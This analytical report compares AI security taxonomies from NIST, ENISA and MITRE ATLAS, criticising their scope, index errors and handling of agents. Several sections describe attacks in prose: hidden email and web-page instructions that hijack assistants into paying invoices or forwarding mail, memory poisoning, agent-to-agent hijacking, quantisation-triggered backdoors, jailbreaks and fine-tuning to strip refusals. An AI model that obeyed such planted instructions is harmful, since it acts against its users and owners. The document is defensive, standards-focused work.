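The NIST taxonomy excludes some subjects on purpose, such as accidents and ordinary break-ins. It has little on agents, partly because there was little research on them in March 2025. Its index also mistakenly omits several attacks that the text describes.

### Deliberate exclusions

Vassilev and colleagues exclude design flaws that cause failures without an attacker, such as an inaccurate model, because research on adversarial machine learning does not cover them. That gap in the research does not show that readers can do without the subject. Vassilev gives a better reason in his 2025 slides, which class errors, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and implementation flaws as "inherent" risks that other standards address. The exclusion also leaves out cases in which an agent does harm that no attacker wanted.

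Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute objected to this emphasis on intent when it reviewed the 2019 draft. *Comments on NIST IR 8269* gives the example of a vision system that a hat can confuse. A hat designed to fool the system causes a security violation if the system controls access, but is only a robustness concern if a store uses the system for another purpose. On this view, the wearer's intent does not make the error a security violation. The objection is a good one when deciding which failures to fix first, but intent still matters when choosing a defence, because someone who designs hats to fool a camera will probably try another when the first stops working.

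Accidents also matter to defenders, because some defences against attacks make ordinary failures more common. Adversarial training, for instance, can make a sign classifier less accurate on clean signs, and a reader who uses only the index will miss this.

The second exclusion is conventional cyberattacks, including attacks on the platform that runs a model. NIST leaves these to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. This avoids duplication, but it can separate attacks that do the same damage. For example, a rival could steal a company's model by querying it or by downloading its parameters with a stolen password, but NIST classifies only the first as model extraction. The second is an ordinary break-in and has no NISTAML identifier.

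The boundary is not entirely consistent either. Vassilev and colleagues count it as model extraction when researchers recover a simple neural network from the electromagnetic signals of the hardware running it. They also include Rowhammer, an attack that disturbs a computer's memory cells to infer secrets stored in them. Both are hardware attacks that would also work on other secrets. The exclusion is still reasonable if a security team also uses a conventional taxonomy. Vassilev and colleagues add that some problems in AI security may belong to neither field.

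The taxonomy also excludes privacy leaks that happen during training, covering only those that can occur once a model is deployed. Cryptographic methods can protect data during training, but a model trained with them may still leak information later, so the later leaks deserve separate study. However, not every organisation uses those methods. If several hospitals train a model together and the central server infers patients' details from the hospitals' updates, that leak is outside the taxonomy's scope.

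NIST also makes no recommendations about risk tolerance, the level of risk that an organisation or society should accept, because this depends on the application. This is sensible, since the same error rate on altered images would be a nuisance in a holiday album but could kill people if the images were of stop signs.

Vassilev and colleagues deliberately do not address how organisations should decide whether to develop or use AI systems when attacks are multiplying and defences are unreliable. They refer readers to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and other guidance instead. They do offer one tool, *Pareto optimality*, which means discarding any option if another is better in one respect and no worse in the others.

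Suppose a car maker has three sign classifiers:

| Classifier | Clean signs read correctly | Altered signs read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 40% |
| B | 93% | 65% |
| C | 92% | 60% |

The company can discard C because B is better on both measures. The choice between A and B depends partly on q, the share of all signs that have been altered. A reads 96 − 56q per cent of signs correctly and B reads 93 − 28q per cent, so B is better overall only when q is above 3/28, or about 11%. Few roads have that many altered signs, but the company might still choose B if it thinks attackers will pick the most dangerous junctions. It could not get that decision from any general taxonomy.

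NIST does not claim that its taxonomy is complete. Vassilev and colleagues count 11,354 references, about 264 a month, and their bibliography has 449 entries. That gap alone is not a serious criticism, since one class in a taxonomy can cover hundreds of papers.

A bigger problem is that the taxonomy covers the most widely studied attacks, and new attacks have had little study. One such attack exploits *quantisation*, which stores a model's parameters less precisely so that it can run on a phone. An attacker can publish a language model that seems harmless at full precision but becomes harmful when a user quantises it, so testing only the original may not reveal the problem. Vassilev and colleagues describe this attack in their closing discussion, but it has no identifier of its own. The closest is NISTAML.051, which covers poisoned models from suppliers.

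The Software Engineering Institute also criticised the 2019 draft for its academic perspective and asked for an operational one. The 2025 edition partly addresses this with sections on real attacks. In one case, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using the optimisation methods common in the research literature. But the taxonomy does not record how common each attack is, so a company cannot use it to decide which ones to test for first.

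### Agents

The taxonomy's section on agents is two paragraphs long. In it, Vassilev and colleagues explain that agents face many of the same attacks as other generative AI systems, including prompt injection, but that a hijacked agent can also run code or send private data to the attacker. Vassilev repeated in his slides that research on agent security was at an early stage, and added that NIST was working with OWASP on the subject.

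Agents also appear elsewhere in the document. It describes how an attacker can use direct prompting to make an agent run harmful database commands, and it mentions AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether data returned by tools can hijack an agent. Most attacks on agents would probably fit an existing class, but the classification would omit facts about the agent that determine how much harm the attack can do.

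NIST's taxonomy has a dimension for the attacker's capabilities but none for the agent's permissions, such as which tools it may use. Suppose two companies build email assistants on the same model. One can only summarise messages, while the other can also pay invoices. An attacker sends both companies an email with a hidden instruction to pay a false invoice. The first assistant might produce a strange summary, and the second might transfer the money. Under NIST's scheme, both attacks are indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) through resource control, with an integrity violation as the goal. Leaving out permissions is odd, since limiting them is one of NIST's main suggestions for reducing the harm from prompt injection.

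Agents that save notes from one task to use in later ones create a different problem. An attacker could put a hidden instruction on a web page on Monday, have the agent save it as a note, and remove the page on Tuesday. The agent might then follow the instruction on Friday. The closest match in the taxonomy is *knowledge base poisoning*, in which an attacker plants a document in a database that a model consults. It is listed as a technique within indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) and has no identifier of its own. An incident report that recorded only NISTAML.015 would not show whether deleting the page was enough or whether somebody also had to clean the agent's memory.

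The classes fit least well when several agents work together. In the taxonomy, direct prompting comes from the system's main user and indirect injection comes from a third party. Suppose a web page hijacks a research agent, which then asks a purchasing agent to buy something. The purchasing agent receives the request from its normal user, the research agent, so the second step looks like direct prompting, even though the attacker never had access to the purchasing agent. Vassilev and colleagues cover injections that spread by email from one model to another, but they do not discuss how far one agent should trust another, which a designer would have to change to prevent the purchase.

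### What NIST has done since

NIST has started several projects that cover agents, most of them about managing risk. *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), NIST's slides from a meeting on 14 January, gives their status at that time.

The Cyber AI Profile guides organisations' cybersecurity programmes on securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. In January 2026 it was a preliminary draft, and NIST planned an initial public draft and another workshop before the final version. Participants in earlier working sessions had complained about the lack of a common taxonomy. NIST had already published its own taxonomy to meet that need, so publication alone does not seem to have been enough.

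NIST was also developing *control overlays*, which adapt standard security measures to particular uses. The planned overlays cover agents, language models, prediction and classification. NIST's cybersecurity centre was still exploring a project on identities for agents. These could help with the purchasing example if they let one agent check who is behind a request.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the US commerce secretary created within NIST in June 2025, has worked on agents more directly. On 8 January 2026 it asked the public for information on securing agents, with a deadline of 9 March. Its questions covered threats specific to agents, gaps in existing cybersecurity methods, and ways to limit and monitor an agent's access. CAISI intended the answers to inform voluntary guidelines.

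CAISI also tests models and, according to NIST, found that those from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack as agents than leading American ones. It reported security flaws to three American AI companies, which fixed them. OpenAI credited CAISI with finding a chain of flaws that could compromise ChatGPT's agent mode.

These projects could reduce the harm from attacks on agents, but they do not replace a classification. Even if a company follows an overlay's advice to limit what its email assistant may pay for, an investigator still needs a name for any attack that gets past the limit.

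### Errors in the index

The 2025 index has 36 entries for specific attacks but only 23 different identifiers, because some attacks appear under more than one goal or system type. Most of the predictive AI entries match the text well, but the generative AI entries are less reliable, as the comparison below shows.

| Subject | Index | Text or diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Availability attacks through indirect prompt injection | No entry | NISTAML.016 |
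| Time-consuming background tasks | No entry | NISTAML.017 |
| Increased computation in generative AI | No entry | An availability attack in the diagram |
| Model extraction from generative AI | No entry | In the diagram, and in the text under data extraction (.038) |
| Misuse | Only prompt injection (.018) | The diagram also has fine-tuning circumvention, indirect prompt injection, and data and backdoor poisoning |
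| Training data attacks (.037) | A privacy compromise | A passage on poisoning during training |
| Misaligned outputs (.027) | A separate integrity attack | A section on integrity attacks through indirect prompt injection (.015) |
| Data poisoning (.013) | An availability attack, and for generative AI also an integrity attack | A section called "Availability Poisoning" |
| Supply chain attacks on generative AI (.05) | Only model poisoning (.051) | A section that also covers data poisoning |
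| Attribute inference | No entry | A privacy attack in the text, under reconstruction (.032) |

In *attribute inference*, an attacker who already knows some facts about a person in the training data works out another, sensitive fact about them. For example, someone who knows a patient's age and postcode might use a model to infer the patient's diagnosis.

The generative AI index lists data poisoning, backdoor poisoning and targeted poisoning, but their identifiers appear in the text only beside passages about predictive AI. NISTAML.013, for example, leads to a discussion of spam filters. The passage on poisoning a language model's training data has no identifier.

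In June 2025, NIST posted a notice on its publication page of an error on page x, the first page of the index. The notice refers readers to a list of potential updates but does not describe the error. Page x contains the predictive AI index and the availability group for generative AI, so the error may be the omission of .016 and .017. It cannot be the missing misuse attacks or the missing model extraction entry, because those belong on page xi.

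The NIST taxonomy's groups overlap because four of the five describe what an attacker wants to achieve, while the fifth, supply chain attacks, describes how an attack arrives. If a company downloads a sign classifier that contains a backdoor, the attack is both a supply chain attack and an integrity violation. An auditor who counts incidents by group must count this one twice or choose between the groups. Neither of NIST's diagrams has a circle for supply chain attacks. A separate field for the attacker's route would avoid the overlap and still let a buyer find all the risks from suppliers.

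The three separate identifiers for model poisoning are hard to apply early in an investigation. An engineer may discover that somebody has changed a model's parameters before learning what the change does. "Model poisoning" is plainly the right name, but the engineer cannot yet choose between .011 (availability) and .026 (integrity). A database should therefore allow the name without a number until the engineer knows more.

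For an auditor, the taxonomy's most serious faults are those that leave a test off a checklist. A company that checks only the attacks listed under misuse will try harmful prompts but may never test whether a customer can use its fine-tuning service to remove the model's refusals. It may also overlook model extraction, although researchers have extracted part of a commercial language model through ordinary queries. The auditor can add model extraction to the checklist using identifier .031 from the predictive AI index, but the taxonomy has no identifier for fine-tuning circumvention.

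A program that accepts only identifiers in the index will reject a report that correctly uses .016 or .017. A program that counts every .037 as a privacy compromise may include poisoning attacks that leaked nothing. Storing the system type and group with the identifier would at least keep all 36 entries distinct. Programs that assume three-digit identifiers may also fail later, because the privacy group has already used .031 to .039. The misleading names for .013 and .027 matter less because a note in the software can explain them.

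Vassilev and colleagues call the NIST taxonomy's terms and definitions "a starting point" and say that they are not exhaustive. That is a fair answer to complaints about agents or quantisation, which were newer subjects, but a weaker one to complaints about the index, which omits attacks that the same document describes. NIST added the index to help practitioners communicate consistently, and Vassilev hoped that companies would build compliance products on it. Until NIST publishes a corrected version, those companies should check each entry against the text and keep their own list of corrections.

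## ENISA's AI reports: threats by asset and by lifecycle stage

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by what an attacker wants and can do. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, starts with the assets an organisation needs to protect and considers anything that might harm them, including careless employees and floods.

The EU set up ENISA in 2004 and strengthened it in 2019. The agency advises governments and companies, contributes to EU policy and works on security certification. Its reports on AI are not legally binding. Two of them, *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020) and *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), classify threats to machine learning. The same expert working group advised on both, but they use different categories.

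### Assets and threats in the 2020 report

ENISA distinguishes between protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and using AI to commit crimes. The 2020 report is mainly about protecting AI systems, especially machine learning. It does not cover ethics, compliance with data protection law or the risks of particular industries.

Its method has five steps. A company making a road sign classifier would first decide which security properties the system needs, such as correct answers and constant availability. It would then map the system's parts and their connections to other systems. Next, it would identify the assets that need protection, such as the labelled photographs and the trained model. For each asset, it would work out which threats could compromise the properties it chose. Finally, it would look for vulnerabilities, usually by studying known attacks, to see whether those threats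 could affect its system.

ENISA defines an asset as anything that has value and therefore needs protection, and sorts AI assets into six categories. *Data* includes training and test sets. *Models* includes algorithms and parameters as well as finished models. *Actors* are the people and companies involved, from data scientists to cloud providers. *Processes* are activities such as labelling and training. *Environment and tools* covers hardware, networks and software libraries. *Artefacts* is a mixed category that includes access lists, data indexes and business models.

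An annex matches each asset with one or more of 12 lifecycle phases, from choosing a business goal to assessing whether the system was worth building. It places labelled datasets in data pre-processing, for example, and processors in every phase.

For the threats themselves, ENISA adapted the eight groups of its general threat taxonomy, which is not specific to AI.

| Group | What it covers | Entries | Example |
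|---|---|---|---|
| Nefarious activity or abuse | Malicious acts meant to steal, alter or destroy a target | 39 | Data poisoning |
| Eavesdropping, interception or hijacking | Listening to, interrupting or taking over communications | 5 | Data theft |
| Physical attacks | Destroying, stealing or breaking into physical assets | 5 | Sabotage of hardware |
| Unintentional damage | Harm that nobody intended | 19 | A badly configured system |
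| Failures or malfunctions | Hardware or software that works badly or not at all | 15 | Missing documentation |
| Outages | Unexpected loss of service or quality | 2 | A network outage |
| Disasters | Sudden accidents and natural catastrophes | 2 | A flood |
| Legal | Legal action by third parties | 9 | A broken service agreement |

With general groups, a company can add AI threats to the list of risks it already keeps. But the groups are very uneven. Evasion, poisoning, backdoors and most kinds of model theft all fall under nefarious activity, so the grouping does not distinguish between them.

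The total is also unclear. ENISA counts 74 threats, but the annex that describes them has 96 entries with 72 different names. Twenty-one of those names appear in two or three groups. ENISA says some threats repeat because they can happen by accident or on purpose.

### One labelling mistake in three groups

For example, ENISA lists "label manipulation or weak labelling" under nefarious activity, under unintentional damage and under failures or malfunctions. If volunteers label photographs for the road sign company, an attacker among them might deliberately label some stop signs "speed limit", and a tired volunteer might do the same by accident.

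The affected assets are data and processes each time. The asset annex lists data labelling under pre-processing, and training data under model building, training and transfer learning, in which a developer adapts an existing model. A wrong label can therefore enter in one phase and cause harm in several later ones.

The impacts are less consistent. ENISA records whether each threat can harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. For the attack on labels, it lists integrity and availability. For the accident, it lists only availability, although it writes in the same entry that the accident may have the same effects as an attack. For the malfunction, it lists integrity and confidentiality, even though the description is copied from the attack's and a wrong label does not reveal confidential information.

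This matters because ENISA derives the impact on ten further properties from those three. A loss of integrity, for instance, may also harm accountability. A company that followed these rules would consider accountability if an attacker had mislabelled the stop signs but not if a volunteer had done so by mistake, though the car would misread the sign either way. The volunteer's mistake also fits another entry under unintentional damage, "manipulation of labelled data", which affects integrity and confidentiality but not availability.

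Repeating a threat under several categories can work better than this. ENISA also repeats "corruption of data indexes", which are the lookup structures that help a program find records. In the entry under malfunctions, it keeps the accidental causes, such as a system crash, and removes the attacks. It also removes the impact on confidentiality, which makes sense because that impact came from attackers who timed their searches to infer hidden records. The entry under legal threats is harder to explain, because it includes the attacks but not the loss of confidentiality, and it doesn't mention any legal action.

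Entries also overlap within groups. Four entries under nefarious activity deal with evasion, including "adversarial examples" and "misclassification based on adversarial examples". "Elevation of privilege" normally means gaining unauthorized access rights, but ENISA uses it for extracting a model's parameters and for membership inference, which is finding out whether certain data was in the training set. Someone looking for advice on membership inference would probably not look under "elevation of privilege".

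The 2020 report mostly omits the last of its five steps. ENISA left vulnerabilities for later work because they depend on how an organisation uses a system. That is a fair reason, since volunteer labelling, for example, is a serious weakness only if nobody checks the labels. But the omission means readers get dozens of threats and little help in deciding which apply to them.

### Thirteen threats in the 2021 report

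The 2021 report lists fewer threats and gives much more space to countermeasures. ENISA collected more than 200 documents, about half of them on security, and consulted its working group. It reduced the 2020 threats to six main threats and seven sub-threats, then linked each one to vulnerabilities and to 37 *controls*, or measures that reduce a risk.

ENISA's "taxonomy" in this report classifies algorithms rather than attacks. It sorts 40 common algorithms by ENISA's count (the annex lists 42) according to features such as the type of data they use and how they learn. ENISA meant it to connect threats and controls to particular algorithms, and in a few places it does. For example, label modification affects only supervised learning, because other methods have no labels to corrupt. But ENISA concludes that its controls can apply to all the algorithms and that only the technical details differ,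 so a reader can mostly use the threats and controls without the taxonomy.

The lifecycle now has ten stages: data collection, cleaning, pre-processing, model design, training, testing, optimisation, evaluation, deployment and monitoring. Monitoring includes the time when the model is in use. The table lists all thirteen threats, with sub-threats after a colon.

| Threat | What happens | Stages |
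|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Small changes to an input cause a large change in the output | Monitoring |
| Evasion: white-box or grey-box examples | The attacker uses knowledge of the model to design the altered input | Monitoring |
| Oracle | The attacker queries a model to learn about it or its training data | Monitoring |
| Poisoning | The attacker alters data or the model to change its behaviour | All except testing and evaluation |
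| Poisoning: label modification | The attacker corrupts the labels of training data | Collection, cleaning, pre-processing and training |
| Model or data disclosure | Information about the model or its data leaks | All |
| Disclosure: data | Data that the system uses leaks | All |
| Disclosure: model | The model's parameters or other internals leak | Design to monitoring |
| Compromise of components | Someone tampers with a software library or development tool | All |
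| Failure or malfunction | The application stops working properly | Deployment and monitoring |
| Failure: human error | Somebody makes a mistake that causes a failure | All |
| Failure: denial of service | An unsuitable input, or one designed to need too much computation, blocks the service | Monitoring |
| Failure: unreported incident | A team does not tell the incident response team about a security problem | All |

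Organising threats by stage helps divide up work. A team that cleans data can see that it should plan for poisoning and leaks but can leave evasion to others. The NIST taxonomy gives that team less guidance because its only main stages are training and deployment.

However, ENISA does not clearly separate when something goes wrong from when it causes harm. It lists human error at all ten stages, but lists the broader threat that includes it, failure or malfunction, at only two. Presumably a mistake in data collection leads to a failure after deployment. The NIST taxonomy avoids this confusion because it classifies attacks by when the attacker acts.

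### From poisoning to controls

The most useful part of the 2021 report is an annex that maps each threat to its vulnerabilities and each vulnerability to one or more controls. Another annex gives examples of how to implement the controls. ENISA lists 11 vulnerabilities for poisoning, not counting the one for label modification. The table shows six of them.

| Vulnerability | Control | Example |
|---|---|---|
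| The model is easy to poison | Choose a more resilient design | Bagging, which combines models trained on different samples of the data |
| Too little data to resist poisoning | Enlarge the training set | Adding altered copies of existing images |
| Nobody detects poisoned samples | Clean the training data | RONI, which rejects samples that make the model worse |
| No check for poisoning | Test the model after evaluation | STRIP, which alters inputs and watches the predictions |
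| Poor management of access rights | Give each role only the access it needs | Separating people's duties |
| Poor data management | Follow data security requirements | Classifying data by sensitivity |

The road sign company could use this chain against an attacker who uploads stop signs with a white square and labels them "speed limit". The company could restrict who may add photographs, clean the data before training and test the finished model. The list combines technical methods with office procedures, which is sensible because a rule about who can change the data may stop an attack that no algorithm would detect.

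The chain is less useful for judging which controls work. When Barreno and colleagues tested the RONI defence on spam filters, it missed most of the attack messages aimed at a single email. ENISA recommends RONI, along with a variant called tRONI, against poisoning in general. It qualifies its advice on enlarging the training set, which it says works better against attacks that lower a model's overall performance than against backdoors.

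STRIP has a different limitation, which is that it needs a photograph with the white square in it, and the company may not have one before release. The test changes a photograph drastically and checks whether the model's predictions vary, as a sound model's should. When the photograph contains the square, a model with a backdoor may keep answering "speed limit" whatever else changes. ENISA also warns that STRIP may be too slow for large datasets.

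ENISA acknowledges most of these limits. It writes that there is "no silver bullet", that attackers can adapt to some controls, and that researchers had no standard way to compare controls designed for machine learning. Some controls conflict, since a model that people can easily understand may also be easier to fool. Withholding details about a model may also achieve little, because attackers often need very few of them.

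Several of the vulnerabilities add no information to the chain. "Model easy to poison" restates the threat without explaining why, and "Lack of control for poisoning" is just the absence of the recommended control. A more informative entry would name a property that an engineer could check, such as whether anyone can upload training photographs without review. The entry on unreliable sources of labels comes closer.

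The chain can also lead to the wrong technique. For an input designed to use too much computation, ENISA lists "use of uncontrolled data" as the vulnerability and checking all data as the control. The suggested techniques for that control include RONI, which checks training samples and would do nothing about a slow query to a trained model. Limiting the computation time per query would address the threat more directly.

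### Where the categories break down

The thirteen threats are of different kinds. Evasion is a method of attack, disclosure is a result, and human error is a cause. An unreported incident happens only after something else has gone wrong. If an employee accidentally publishes patient records and tells nobody, the events fit data disclosure, human error and an unreported incident. The last two count as types of failure or malfunction, although the software may have worked perfectly.

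Unreported incidents still matter, because a leak usually does less harm if the security team hears about it within an hour rather than a month later. But failing to report is a weakness in the organisation's response, so it would fit better in the list of vulnerabilities.

Oracle attacks and disclosure overlap for a similar reason. An oracle attack is a way of getting information by querying the model, and disclosure means that information has got out. When someone queries the HIV clinic's model and learns that a man was a patient there, both terms apply. (NIST would call it a privacy compromise.) ENISA says in a footnote that oracle attacks could be a sub-threat of disclosure, but that it separated them to give each "a fair representation". The separation has some merit, since query limits might slow an oracle attack but would not stop an employee from copying the patient files. Anyone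 counting incidents still needs a rule for choosing between the two.

The report's scope is also unclear. ENISA excludes threats to the supporting infrastructure, such as the servers that run a model, but its example of failure or malfunction is an application that is often unavailable because a third party's infrastructure is inadequate.

ENISA is similarly unclear about a camera system that misreads a muddy stop sign. Its definition excludes failures that occur because a model is not accurate enough for real-life conditions, which seems to rule out the mud. But the annex lists "lack of consideration of real-life conditions in training the model" as a vulnerability to failure, and recommends making the model resilient to its environment. An engineer who read only the definition would leave the muddy sign out of a risk assessment, even though the annex gives reason to include it.

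The 2020 report has a similar contradiction. In a footnote, ENISA assumes that the sources of an AI system's data are secure, but its list of threats includes compromised data providers.

### Why include accidents at all?

The NIST taxonomy leaves accidents out, but an organisation that runs an AI system can't ignore them. If the road sign company loses its training data, it needs a backup whether a criminal encrypted the files or a technician deleted them, and it may not know for some time which happened. A list limited to attacks could leave it without a plan for the technician's mistake.

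Many controls also work against both deliberate attacks and accidents. Checking a sample of labels can catch a malicious volunteer's false labels as well as a tired volunteer's mistakes, and restricting access reduces the harm that either can do. ENISA recognises this in its list of threat actors, which includes employees who corrupt a dataset by accident. The proposed AI Act, as it stood in 2023, similarly required high-risk systems to be accurate and robust as well as secure.

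The objection is that intent still affects which controls are enough. Suppose the company checks 1% of its labels. If a careless volunteer mislabels 1,000 photographs, the check will probably find about ten of the errors. An attacker who needs only 20 poisoned photographs has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of having none of them checked. A company that treated both as "bad labels" might think it was safe from the attacker because it kept finding the volunteer's errors.

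A taxonomy probably works best if it includes accidents but records the cause of each threat separately. The eight threat groups in ENISA's 2020 report roughly do this, although the entries within them are unreliable. The 2021 report doesn't separate causes, so it counts both an attacker overloading the system and an employee's mistake as failures.

The 2020 list is also too broad in places. It includes "vendor lock-in", which means depending on one supplier with no realistic alternative, and ENISA concedes that this may not be a cybersecurity threat. Another entry covers organisations that do not understand AI or how to build a business on it. These are real problems, but listing them beside data theft makes it harder for a security team to know what it is responsible for. Neither report ranks its threats by likelihood; ENISA leaves that to assessments of particular uses.

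### What the reports miss about chatbots

Both reports came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they say little about systems that generate text. In 2020 ENISA mentioned criminals who might hack a chatbot to steal credit card details. In 2021 ENISA included GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, in its list of algorithms. ENISA described it as producing human-like text but filed it under classification, the task of choosing a category for an input.

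Most of the threats in ENISA's 2021 report fit a classifier better than a chatbot. In an indirect prompt injection, for example, an attacker might use white text on a white web page to tell an assistant to forward the user's emails. The closest threat in the report is evasion, which ENISA compares to an optical illusion. But the hidden text is not a small distortion, and the assistant reads it correctly and then follows it. Adding random noise to the input, one of the suggested controls for evasion, would do little against a plainly worded instruction.

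Jailbreaks fit even less well. A user who gets a chatbot to write a poison recipe has not altered the model and may not have extracted any private data, and the service keeps running for everyone else. Under human error, ENISA mentions people who use an application for purposes its developers did not foresee, but a jailbreak is not a mistake. The list has no threat for deliberate misuse of a working model.

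Other parts are less dated. An attacker can still poison a language model's training text or tamper with a library that its developers use. ENISA also recommends giving each role only the access it needs. It had users and developers in mind, but the principle also applies to agents, such as the email assistant that could pay invoices. A company could therefore keep many of the 2021 controls and use another source for newer attacks.

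### What ENISA has published since

As of December 2026, ENISA does not appear to have replaced either list of threats, but it has published related guidance. The most substantial is the *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI*, published in June 2023, in which Polemi and Praça write that the two earlier reports do not fully cover the AI lifecycle, the supporting infrastructure or the supply chain. Both had served on the working group for the 2020 report.

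The criticism of the lifecycle is correct, because neither the 12 phases in ENISA's 2020 report nor the 10 stages in its 2021 report include retiring a system. A hospital that stops using a diagnostic model may still have copies of the model and of the patient records used to train it, and a thief could steal either.

The framework has three layers. The bottom layer is ordinary cybersecurity for the computers and networks that run an AI system. The middle layer covers AI itself, including its lifecycle, threats and controls, and the top layer covers particular industries. The hospital would secure its network, then its diagnostic model, and then follow any practices specific to health care. The bottom layer adds the infrastructure that ENISA excluded in 2021, which matters because protecting a model is of limited use if anyone can break into the server.

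Polemi and Praça present the framework as building on existing work, so it supplements the earlier reports rather than replacing them. They divide general threats to computer systems more simply, into adversarial, accidental and environmental. This is easier to apply than the eight groups of 2020, though legal threats have no obvious place in it. The same list of threat types also includes "vulnerability", which they define as a weakness that an attacker might exploit. This small mistake blurs the distinction between threats and vulnerabilities, on which the chain from threat to vulnerability to control depends.

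ENISA also surveyed the national authorities that would monitor AI security and found that few were ready to do so. Another ENISA report from 2023 covered technical standards. According to Digital Watch's *ENISA explores cybersecurity of AI and standardisation*, the agency recommended a standard AI terminology for cybersecurity. Its own earlier reports would have benefited from one.

ENISA's more recent work has focused less on attacks against AI. Its 2025 guidance on NIS2, the main EU cybersecurity directive, covers general subjects such as risk management and incident handling, and its annual threat reports describe incidents of all kinds. Its July 2026 paper on the most advanced AI models is mainly about how quickly attackers can use AI to find and exploit flaws in ordinary software (ENISA, 2026).

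Figures that one organisation gave ENISA help explain the change of focus. The organisation recorded about 80 catalogued software vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025 and nearly 500 in the first quarter of 2026. With tools based on the most advanced AI models, the number rose to about 500 a day. ENISA mentions model poisoning and attacks through the AI supply chain, but most of its recommendations concern faster patching, detection and response.

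The European Commission sent its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) to EU governments in July. According to a Commission factsheet, *Reinforcing the EU's cybersecurity preparedness* (2026), ENISA was to begin issuing further guidance, best practices and advisories in the third quarter of the year. The factsheet suggests that these will concentrate on attackers who use AI.

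*prEN 18282*, a draft standard from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, may do more to update the 2021 report than anything ENISA has planned. It covers cybersecurity for AI systems, including adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in models, and is meant to support the AI Act. It also sets objective criteria for deciding whether a security measure achieves its purpose, which ENISA's 37 controls lack. The draft went out for formal comment in May 2026, and CEN-CENELEC has scheduled publication for January 2027.

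## MITRE ATLAS: attacks as steps taken by an adversary

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) breaks attacks down into the steps an adversary takes. For example, someone who wants to fool a company's image classifier may first have to learn which model it uses, get into the network and copy a file. ENISA's lists cover what could go wrong with each asset, but not how an attacker would get from one threat to the next.

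### Tactics, techniques and case studies

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older knowledge base of attacks on ordinary computer systems. In both, a *tactic* is what the attacker wants to achieve at one step, such as getting into a network. A *technique* is a way of achieving it, such as logging in with somebody's valid account. A *sub-technique* is a more specific version of a technique. A *case study* describes one attack as a series of steps and gives the tactic and technique for each. ATLAS also lists mitigations and links them to techniques.

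Most of the tactics come from ATT&CK. At the launch, MITRE counted 14 of the 16 as imports in its *June 2021* (2021) release notes. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry for security analysts, explains the two specific to ATLAS. *AI Model Access* covers how much of the model an attacker can reach, from sending it queries to holding its parameters. *AI Attack Staging* covers preparation needed only for attacks on models, such as training a copy of the model to practise on.

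ATLAS has grown quickly, mostly by adding techniques and case studies.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 16 | 101 | About 69 | 57 |

The figures for September 2025 come from MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and the tactic and technique counts for May 2026 come from the data file MITRE (2026) released on 27 May. The case study count in the last row is from August and comes from EC-Council, a company that certifies security professionals. MITRE now publishes monthly releases, so the totals are probably higher by December. EC-Council also gives a total of 170 techniques, which includes sub-techniques. Anyone who quotes a number should therefore name the release and say what the number counts.

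A technique can belong to more than one tactic. For example, fooling a malware detector lets an attacker avoid detection (the tactic *Defense Evasion*) and may also be the harm the attacker wanted (*Impact*). A count by tactic can therefore include the same act twice, as with prompt injection in NIST's index.

The division between ATLAS and ATT&CK is also becoming less clear. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version of ATT&CK added techniques focused on AI, so a security team may now need to consult both frameworks.

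### How an entry gets in

Anyone can propose a technique, a mitigation or a case study through the ATLAS website, but much of the recent growth came from Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started with its member organisations in 2024. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 contributors, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, and credit the project with helping to add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies.

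It is less clear how MITRE decides what to accept. Cunningham and Dotter describe an easier way to submit entries, but they don't say who judges them or what a contributor must prove. For ATT&CK, MITRE asks contributors to search the existing entries first and explain what is new about theirs. It often uses submissions to improve existing entries, and it doesn't promise to use every one. ATLAS may work similarly.

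The nearest thing to a published standard of evidence is a label that MITRE added to every technique in September 2025, called *technique maturity*. It has three levels:

- *Feasible*: the technique has worked in research or an academic setting.
- *Demonstrated*: it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system.
- *Realized*: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

At the lowest level, ATLAS can include a technique based only on a laboratory result, although people often describe ATLAS as a record of real attacks.

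### One attack in six steps

In an early case study, "Microsoft Azure Service Disruption", Microsoft's own staff attacked a machine learning service running on its Azure cloud platform. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) divides the attack into six steps. The table gives the technique names used at the time; MITRE has since changed "ML" to "AI" in them.

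| Step | Tactic | Technique | What the team did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance | Search for Victim's Publicly Available Research Materials | Read Microsoft's publications on its models |
| 2 | Initial Access | Valid Accounts | Logged in to the internal network |
| 3 | Collection | ML Artifact Collection | Found the model file and its training data |
| 4 | ML Attack Staging | Craft Adversarial Data | Used both to design inputs that would fool the model |
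| 5 | ML Model Access | ML Model Inference API Access | Reached the live model through an exposed interface |
| 6 | Impact | Evade ML Model | Sent the inputs and fooled the service |

In the NIST taxonomy this is evasion (NISTAML.022) by a white-box attacker. That describes the last step fairly but leaves out how the team gained its detailed knowledge of the model, which was by logging in and finding the files. NIST leaves ordinary break-ins of this kind to other taxonomies.

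The difference affects what a defender would do next. A company that recorded the attack only as evasion might turn to adversarial training, despite its drawbacks. The six steps point to cheaper measures, such as a second login check at step 2 or tighter access to the model file at step 3. Neither would stop every attacker. Someone without the file could train a copy of the model by querying it, but that would take many queries, which the company could watch for.

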